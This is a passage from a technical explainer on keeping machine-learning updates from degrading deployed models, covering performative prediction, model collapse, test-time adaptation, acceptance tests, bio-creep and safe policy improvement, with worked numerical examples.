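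A sudden change in how people respond can have the same effect. In another example from *Performative Prediction*, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. A prediction of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. That produces an outcome of 1, so retraining changes the prediction back to 1. The cycle repeats forever, with a squared error of 1 every time. A constant prediction of ½ would have a squared error of ¼.

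### Settling without improving

Even when retraining converges, the deployed model's loss may rise along the way. Each retraining lowers the loss on the data gathered under the previous model, but deploying the new model changes the data, and that change can raise the loss by more than retraining lowered it.

Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* provides a model in which both effects are easy to calculate. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video, here measured relative to some baseline. A video's average watch time is u + bf, where f is the prediction, u is a stable signal such as the video's quality, and b is the strength of the feedback. Feedback arises because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of p times the squared prediction, which gives

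next f = (u + bf)/(1 + p).

With u = 1, b = 1.5 and p = 1, retraining from a prediction of 0 gives:

| Version | Prediction | Average watch time after deployment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 2.31 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.156 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Limit | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The predictions converge, but the error doubles. Ignoring random variation between viewers, the first retraining lowers the penalised loss on the old data from 1 to 0.5, and deployment then raises it to 1.81. The same happens in every round, so a team that tests each version only on existing data would see an improvement every time.

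The penalty makes retraining converge by shrinking each new prediction. Each round multiplies the prediction's distance from the limit by b/(1 + p), which is 0.75 here. Without the penalty, the factor would be 1.5, and the predictions would run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing without bound. In general, retraining converges if and only if the absolute value of b is below 1 + p or the first prediction is exactly at the limit.

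### What the stable signal secures

The predictions converge to u/(1 + p − b), which is proportional to the signal. With the numbers above, videos with signals of 1 and 2 end up with predictions of 2 and 4. Both are half the actual watch times, but the better video ranks higher. Hardt's theorem guarantees that the predictions converge to the direction of the signal, though not to its size. This holds however the mix of videos people watch changes during retraining, as long as no kind of video appears or disappears entirely.

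The unpenalised loss also has a stable point, u/(1 − b), which is −2 for the first video and −4 for the second. These predictions are exactly right once deployed. For the first video, predicting −2 produces a watch time of 1 − 3 = −2. But they rank the better video lower. In this example, a platform that judged models only by their error after deployment would choose the one that ranks all videos in reverse order.

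Two rounds of retraining are enough to separate the signal from the feedback. The predictions rose by 0.5 and then by 0.375, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying that ratio by 1 + p gives b = 1.5, and the update rule then gives u = 1. This calculation works only if the signal and the feedback stay constant over time.

The ranking is also safe only if the feedback is equally strong for all videos. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and feedback of 1.5, while another has a signal of 1.2 and feedback of 0.5. With a penalty of 1, their predictions converge to 2 and 0.8, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt also covers such cases, but the predictions then converge to a signal distorted by the feedback.

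For rankings, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round can replace the penalty. Hardt proves that this works for positive feedback of any strength, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between predictions and signal by at most b/(u + b), where u is now the overall strength of the signal. If the signal has a strength of 0.1 and the feedback 0.9, an initial angle of 90 degrees falls to at most about 11 degrees after 22 rounds and about 1 degree after 44.

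### When no single model is stable

In the example with a jump at ½, no prediction is stable, because the best prediction becomes 0 after the model predicts ½ or more and 1 after it predicts less. Such jumps also occur in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so the students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

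Stable models can also exist but be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone.) Researchers don't expect an efficient algorithm for either problem. The closer ρ is to 1, the more precise the approximation must be for the problem to be hard.

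This result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. The hard cases have many parameters, each of which must stay between 0 and 1. Without these limits, developers could find a stable model in this setting by solving a system of linear equations, as in the video example. The theorem concerns the worst case, so finding a stable model may still be easy in a particular system with ρ above 1. A stronger penalty can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may also remove the stable models developers care about.

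### Random mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

Their method uses online learning algorithms, which choose a model in each round and then see new data. The regret after T rounds is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the average regret per round approaches zero, even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model. People who respond to a deployed model can't produce harder data than such an opponent could, so the guarantee holds however they respond.

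In each round, the developer deploys the algorithm's model and draws one case from the resulting distribution. After T rounds, the developer picks one of the T models at random. On the cases drawn, no single model's average loss is lower than the sequence's by more than the average regret. Each case comes from the distribution that the deployed model produced, so the sampling errors are zero on average. The random mixture of models is therefore stable, in expectation, to within the average regret. The theorem requires a bounded loss but holds for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one.

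In the example with the jump at ½, retraining on all past outcomes, instead of only the latest, sets each prediction to their average. Starting from 1, the predictions run 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. The outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, and the average squared error approaches ¼. No constant prediction does better on these outcomes, so the mixture of these predictions is nearly stable. For this loss, the bound on the average regret after T rounds is (1 + log T)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Choosing at random between the alternating predictions 0 and 1 would not be stable, because its error is 1, while a constant ½ would have an error of ¼ on the same data.

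For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the bound for gradient descent shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of deployments. If the gradients have a length of at most 1 and no two models are more than 1 apart, reaching a bound of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments. These rates don't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several firms whose models affect each other's data, such as competing navigation apps.

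Stability to within the average regret doesn't mean that later models are better than earlier ones, or that the mixture has a low deployed loss. The comparison uses only the data that the mixture produced. A different model might have a much lower loss on the data it produces, as the optimal model for the students does.

### Models trained on generated data

Generative models change their own data more directly, because their output ends up on the web and in later training sets. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which later generations of models first lose information about rare cases. Eventually they may produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

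With unlimited data and perfect fitting, a model trained only on its own output would reproduce itself exactly, so every model, good or bad, would be performatively stable. Collapse requires errors, which Shumailov and colleagues trace to three sources: finite samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and imperfect training.

When each model is trained only on the previous one's output, finite sampling alone can permanently remove rare words. If a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 words has a 14 per cent chance of missing it. If the sample does miss it, a model that matches the sample exactly gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

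A similar loss occurs with a Gaussian distribution. Suppose each generation estimates the mean and variance from 100 samples of the previous one. The variance estimate is right on average, but random rises and falls multiply over generations. A fall of 20 per cent followed by a rise of 20 per cent, for example, leaves the variance 4 per cent lower. In a typical run, the variance halves about every 69 generations, or about every 6,900 with 10,000 samples. Shumailov and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

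They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model, on text from Wikipedia. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. Each later generation trained on text written by the previous one. These models still learned part of the task, but their perplexity on real text was higher. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. In a second experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

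Generating the text with beam search may have made the problem worse, because beam search looks for highly probable continuations and so produces less varied text than random sampling does. The result is good evidence that language models can collapse, but not of how fast they would collapse with text from the web.

### Replacing data or adding to them

In these experiments, generated text replaced all or most of the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything and adding each generation's output. They analysed linear regression, where the first model's error on fresh data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is some number c. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is cn. If data accumulate, it is

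c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.65c. The new data make up only 1/n of the pool at generation n, so their noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error. For c = 0.1, the errors are:

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | 0.10 | about 0.29 | about 0.52 |
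| All data so far | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.163 |

The middle row shows that accumulation doesn't help merely by providing more data. In the last row, the error still rises with every generation, so the guarantee is of limited harm, not of improvement.

In experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, replacing the data raised the loss on real test data, while accumulating data kept the loss the same or lowered it. The training data were simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. An image model trained on photographs of faces still got worse when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when data were replaced. It kept major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

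In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) studied a different arrangement, in which each generation continues training on all the original data plus output from the latest model. They proved that retraining returns to the best available model after a small disturbance if the original model is good enough and the ratio of generated to real data is low enough. For a type of model that can match the real distribution perfectly, the proof requires a ratio below ½, so more than two thirds of the data must be real. The proof also assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, the model stays near the best one but doesn't reach it.

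The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In their tests with an image generator called EDM, retraining on CIFAR-10 was stable even with equal amounts of real and generated data. On photographs of faces, it was stable only when the ratio of generated to real images was below ½. Training on generated images alone made every model worse. In the mixed runs, EDM's images became less realistic but more varied, so quality can decline without a loss of variety.

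### How much fresh data is enough

In Hardt's analysis of language models, real data are the stable signal. Suppose each generation trains on a mix in which a share r is fresh real text and the rest is output from the latest model. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, each round multiplies the gap between the model's next-token probabilities and the real ones by 1 − r. If r is 10 per cent, the gap halves in about 7 rounds. The gap still closes if r shrinks slowly enough over time. Shares of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually close it, but shares of ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it.

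Keeping all past output makes this correction much slower. If 10 per cent of each addition is real and all additions are the same size, the gap after t rounds is proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. If no real data arrive after the start, the gap never closes. Accumulation limits the build-up of sampling errors but also preserves old mistakes.

A small share of real data can keep a model from deteriorating without limit but still leave it much worse than one trained only on real data. Suppose a model estimates an average from n new examples each generation, with a share r of them real and the rest generated by the previous model. Its squared error settles at 1/(1 − (1 − r)²) times the error from n real examples, which is about 5 times for r = 0.1 and 50 times for r = 0.01. Training on only the real examples in each generation would give 10 and 100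 times the error, because the generated data carry some information from earlier real data.

Recent accounts of model collapse seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent real data qualitatively changes the outcome, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. Both can be true, because a model's error can stay within limits without falling further as data are added. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse, and cites findings that larger models and datasets can make it worse.

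*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, an August 2026 review, still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Some theoretical results are more encouraging even without real data. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive generations of networks settle on a structured dataset, but the analysis covers only linear networks.

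There is much less evidence about released models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, calls the published evidence "mixed" on whether recent releases have become more uniform. Experiments with small models can't settle the question, because developers rarely train on an unselected sample of a model's own output.

Selecting among a model's outputs can add information that the outputs alone lack. For example, Russo's result on imitating successful attempts shows that a policy trained only on its own successes can't have a lower success rate afterwards, if the imitation is exact. The check that separates successes from failures is then the stable signal, so any errors in the check also enter the next model's training data.

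## How can an update be kept from making a deployed model worse?

When the data may have changed since training, a proof about training can't establish whether the next version is safe to deploy. Developers can test each update, limit it to changes that the data support, or monitor the results and undo it if necessary. Some models update themselves during use without any of these safeguards.

### Updates that nobody checks

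Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. Without labels, the training program can't compute the loss, so it needs a substitute. A widely used method called Tent minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. For two classes, the entropy is 0.67 when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when the model is certain.

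Lower entropy doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A model that assigns every image a 100% probability of being a cat has the lowest possible entropy, even if some of the images show dogs. Suppose a classifier scores two cat photographs at 1 and a dog photograph at −1, where positive scores mean "cat", and adaptation can only add the same number to all the scores. Small steps that lower the average entropy raise all three scores, because the average includes two cats and only one dog. By the time the scores are 4, 4 and 2, the average entropy has fallen at every step, from 0.58 to 0.18, but the model now classifies the dog as a cat.

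In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens over long periods. They built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption, such as blur, gradually changed into another, while the difficulty for an unadapted model stayed constant. The table gives the average accuracy of a standard image network in per cent.

| Method | Earlier, shorter benchmark | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
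|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive predictions) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA plus a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA plus a full reset every 1,000 steps) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA did very well on the shorter benchmark but collapsed on the longer one. Of the methods that kept accumulating updates, only EATA stayed above the unadapted model at every difficulty level. With a Vision Transformer, however, EATA reached 38.5 per cent accuracy, against 42.0 for the unadapted model and 50.2 for RDumb, which periodically resets the model. Resetting limits how long damage can build up, though individual updates can still make the model worse.

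Collapse is still a central problem. *RDumb++* (2026) reports that methods which look stable over 10,000 steps often fail over a million, and *SloMo-Fast* (2025) uses the same long streams to expose collapse. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) argue that fixed resets come too early or too late and erase useful learning. Their method resets layers when the model's predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have been over the long run. It starts with the layers nearest the output and resets more of them if the concentration is severe. They report a 44 per cent improvement over the previous best method on the hard streams, where accuracy is low to begin with. But the trigger uses no labels, so a day of camera footage that really is mostly dogs could set it off.

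### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test compares a new version with the current one on labelled cases and allows the update only if the evidence is strong enough. The monotone wrappers for growing training sets work this way. The number of cases needed depends heavily on how the test uses them.

Suppose a new model's observed error rate is one percentage point lower than the old model's, and a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is also lower. On each case, the old model's loss minus the new one's is −1, 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality uses only this range. With n cases, the probability that the observed average exceeds the true one by t or more is at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting this bound to 0.05 with t = 0.01 gives n = 2 × log(20)/0.01², or about 60,000 cases.

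Two versions of a model usually agree on most cases. If exactly one of them is right on 4 per cent of cases, the per-case difference in correctness has a variance of about 0.04. A normal approximation then gives a sample size of n = 1.645² × 0.04/0.01², or about 1,100 cases.

| Test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the measured variance | 5,900 |
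| Normal approximation, both models on the same cases | 1,100 |
| Normal approximation, separate cases for each model, with error rates of 10 and 9 per cent | 4,700 per model |

The two inequalities hold for any sample size, but the normal approximation can be unreliable when the models differ on only a few cases. Passing the test reliably also takes more cases than the figures above. If the true gain is exactly one point, the observed gain falls short of one point about half the time, so an 80 per cent chance of passing takes about 2,500 cases instead of 1,100.

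In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate similar figures for a different kind of certificate, which states that a model's error rate on the cases it chooses to answer is at most 10 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of certification takes 179 cases. Certifying 50 groups at once, with the same overall risk of a mistake, takes 450 cases per group. But if the true rate is 9 per cent, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases. A true rate close to the limit therefore increases the number of cases needed per group much more than certifying many groups does.

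Acceptance tests can also run during training. In *Never Worse, Mostly Better*, Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2023) periodically pause reinforcement learning to decide whether to replace the target network, a slowly updated copy that stabilises training. They replace it only if a test shows that the new one is better with high probability. This reduced the largest drops in performance within a run. They warn that published learning curves are often smoothed, which hides such drops.

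### When small losses add up

Repeating a test weakens its guarantee. As the calculation for wrappers showed, 40 tests at the 5 per cent level guarantee only a 13 per cent chance that no update does harm. One remedy is to make the test stricter with each update. If update number k must pass at a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), the levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many updates follow. Confirming a one-point gain at the fiftieth update then takes about 6,800 cases instead of 1,100.

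A stricter significance level doesn't help if the rule permits small losses. Many updates are meant to make a model faster or cheaper to run, so a developer may only have to show that the error rate hasn't risen by more than, say, one percentage point. Suppose each test has 1,100 cases and exactly one of the two models is correct on 4 per cent of them. A candidate whose error rate is half a point higher than the current model's passes about 21 per cent of the time. If a developer submits 50 candidates, each half a point worse than the version then in use, about ten will pass and the error rate will rise by about five points.

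Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep, because a series of drugs, each "not much worse" than the last, can end with one that barely works. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied it for medical software in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control error rates. Rules that limited the number or share of bad approvals prevented most of it without blocking many useful updates. The guarantees for these rules assume the patient population stays the same.

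A simpler protection is to compare every candidate with the original version as well as the current one. In the example, after two harmful approvals, a third candidate would be 1.5 points worse than the original and would pass that comparison less than 1 per cent of the time.

Regulators have begun to allow planned updates under conditions set in advance. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan". According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, including acceptance criteria, and their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one. The law also provides some protection against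 creep between products. A company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one updated under a plan.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Neither set of rules sets a general numerical limit on how much performance a system can lose over a series of updates, so the protection depends on the criteria in each plan.

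### Policies learned from logged data

A developer can test a new classifier by running it on old cases. This doesn't work for a new policy, because it would have taken different actions and the logs don't show what would have followed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) handles this with importance weighting. The method multiplies each logged episode's return by a weight, which is the product, over all the episode's actions, of the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. It then uses a statistical lower bound on the average weighted return to decide whether to accept the new policy. Using the same data to find and test policies would favour those that happened to look good on it, so the method chooses one candidate using a fifth of the episodes and tests it on the rest.

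The average squared weight multiplies from step to step, as it does with long responses from a language model. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared weight is about 140 after 10 steps. An estimate from 1,400 episodes of the old policy is then roughly as precise as one from 10 episodes of the new policy.

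In a simulation where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, a lower bound that needs no extra assumptions approved a better policy after 900 episodes. A bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, could approve improvements after as few as 50. Its guarantee is only approximate, but fewer than 0.6 per cent of approvals were wrong, when up to 5 per cent were allowed. The method also worked in a simulation based on a large company's advertising data.

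Each approved policy can collect data for the next, but the chance of having approved at least one bad policy grows with each round. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that this chance was at most 2δ over k rounds, where δ is the risk per round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. With δ at 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

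*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) restricts the new policy instead of weighting whole episodes. The method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best among those with enough data.

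Suppose the hallway robot's log contains 1,000 episodes, and that in 100 of them it turned left and then moved carefully in the storeroom. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB can learn to turn left every time, but it can't learn to be careless, because the log contains no careless actions. The return rises from 0.51 to 0.60. With a threshold of 200, SPIBB has to keep turning left 10 per cent of the time, so the policy doesn't change.

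Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 random datasets from a 25-square grid. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst 1 per cent of runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. Some actions occurred only once or twice in the data, and the learner favoured those that had happened to turn out well. SPIBB avoided these failures almost entirely. In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, ordinary learning made the policy worse on average, while SPIBB improved it.

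The theorem behind SPIBB is much weaker than these results. With S states, A actions, returns of at most V in absolute value and a threshold of N, the new policy is, with probability 1 − δ, worse than the old one by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − predicted gain.

In the grid, S = 25, A = 4, V = 1 and γ = 0.95. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, which worked well in the experiments, the first term is 128, although returns in the grid lie between 0 and 1. Reducing this term to 0.2, the whole difference in return between the old policy and the best one, would take a threshold of about 8 million. A variant that can also reduce the probability of rarely tried actions was usually safer in these experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

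The all-or-nothing threshold can waste information. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits the total change in each state, and counts a change to an action's probability more heavily if the data contain few examples of that action. The probability of an action seen 100 times can change ten times as much as that of an action seen once. If people made the logged decisions, the old policy's probabilities may be unknown. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* shows that SPIBB can then use the observed frequencies, but with a looser guarantee.

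### When the environment drifts

All these methods assume that actions will have the same consequences in the future as they did in the logs. The simulation lemma bounds how much a change in those consequences can affect a policy's performance, but the bound is usually far too loose to justify approving an update. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, instead assume that each policy's performance changes smoothly over time, and forecast it.

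Suppose that over the logged period a new policy's estimated return fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.50, while the old one's rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.60. The new policy has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55, but it would do worse today. The method uses importance weighting to estimate what each policy would have earned in every past episode, then fits a curve to those estimates and extends it to forecast future returns. To measure the uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve. It approves an update only if the lower limit of the new policy's forecast is above the upper limit of the old one's.

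The table shows results from a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. The target was for at most 5 per cent of updates to be harmful.

| Drift | Harmful updates, with forecasting | Harmful updates, assuming no drift | Improvement, with forecasting | Improvement, assuming no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
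| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The test that assumed no drift did the most harm when the drift was slow, because it then wrongly approved updates with confidence. When the drift was fast, the returns varied so much that this test rarely approved an update. Forecasting came close to the 5 per cent target but didn't always meet it.

The method requires that the drift come from outside the model, so it doesn't cover a bank whose lending decisions change how its customers behave. It also doesn't cover sudden changes, such as damage to a robot.

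### Adapting with fresh labels

If correct labels arrive soon after each batch of predictions, a system can adapt without forecasting. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with any learner that updates as data arrive. The method runs several copies of the learner, started at different times, so some have learned from a long stretch of data and others only from recent data. After each round, it estimates each copy's accuracy on labelled cases kept out of training, then uses the best copy or a weighted combination for the next round.

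The starting times are spaced so that doubling the number of rounds adds only a constant number of copies. If the distribution has stayed constant since it last changed, at least one copy has learned only from the new distribution and has seen at least a quarter of the data from it. The method estimates accuracy from test results going further and further back, as long as the results from longer and shorter periods agree. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the chosen model's accuracy is then within 1/√(mr) of the best available copy's, where r is the number of rounds since the change and m is the number of test cases per round. With 100 cases per round, this margin is 0.05 after 4 rounds and 0.02 after 25.

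In tests on satellite images, news headlines and research papers collected over many years, the method raised the average accuracy of five learners by 0.13 to 3.24 percentage points, while an older method of the same type often lowered it. But accuracy sometimes dropped just after an abrupt change in the data, because the latest labels still came from the old distribution.

### Which shifts can be repaired

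Labels are often too slow or expensive for this, so developers may try to correct for a shift by reweighting old data. Priye and colleagues tested when that works, using a model that sorts customers' requests by purpose and declines to answer when it is unsure. At least 90 per cent of its answers were supposed to be correct. The researchers changed the data in controlled ways:

| Change | Response | Correct answers | Share of requests answered |
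|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fall outside the known purposes | None | 75.3% | – |
| Same | Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Same | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | New labels | – | 0% |

Reweighting restored the target after the mix of requests changed, but only when it used the true proportions, and the model then answered fewer than half of all requests. The last two rows show simulated concept shift, which reweighting can't repair because the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same.

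Monitoring was slow to catch this second kind of shift. When 2.5 per cent of confident correct answers became wrong, a monitor that labelled 5 per cent of the traffic raised an alarm within 2,000 checks only 11.3 per cent of the time.

### Monitoring the deployed loss

A monitor that repeats an ordinary significance test every day will eventually raise a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this. Suppose an error rate of up to 10 per cent is acceptable. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each wrong answer and by 0.944 after each right one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944, which is just under 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues.

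If the error rate rises to 15 per cent, the alarm sounds after about 245 labelled cases. If the clinic checks only one diagnosis in 20, it treats about 4,900 patients before the alarm sounds and makes about 245 more errors than at the old rate. Detecting a rise to 11 per cent takes about 5,500 labelled cases, even with factors chosen for that rise (1.1 and 0.989). With the original factors, the score would tend to shrink and the alarm might never sound, so practical tests combine several sets of factors or adjust them as data arrive.

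*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) also allows for uncertainty about the original loss. Its monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the deployed loss exceeds an upper bound on the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance. It therefore tends to ignore shifts that change the inputs but do little harm.

An alarm doesn't show whether the update or a change in the outside world caused the rise, and going back to the old version helps only if the update caused it. To find out, a developer can keep the old version running for a random share of users. Both versions then face the same conditions, and the comparison includes how people respond to each. This takes more data than testing both models on the same cases. In the earlier example, it takes about 4,700 users per version. The comparison can also mislead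 when users affect one another, as drivers with the same navigation app do. A route that saves time for 5 per cent of them may be jammed once every driver has the update.
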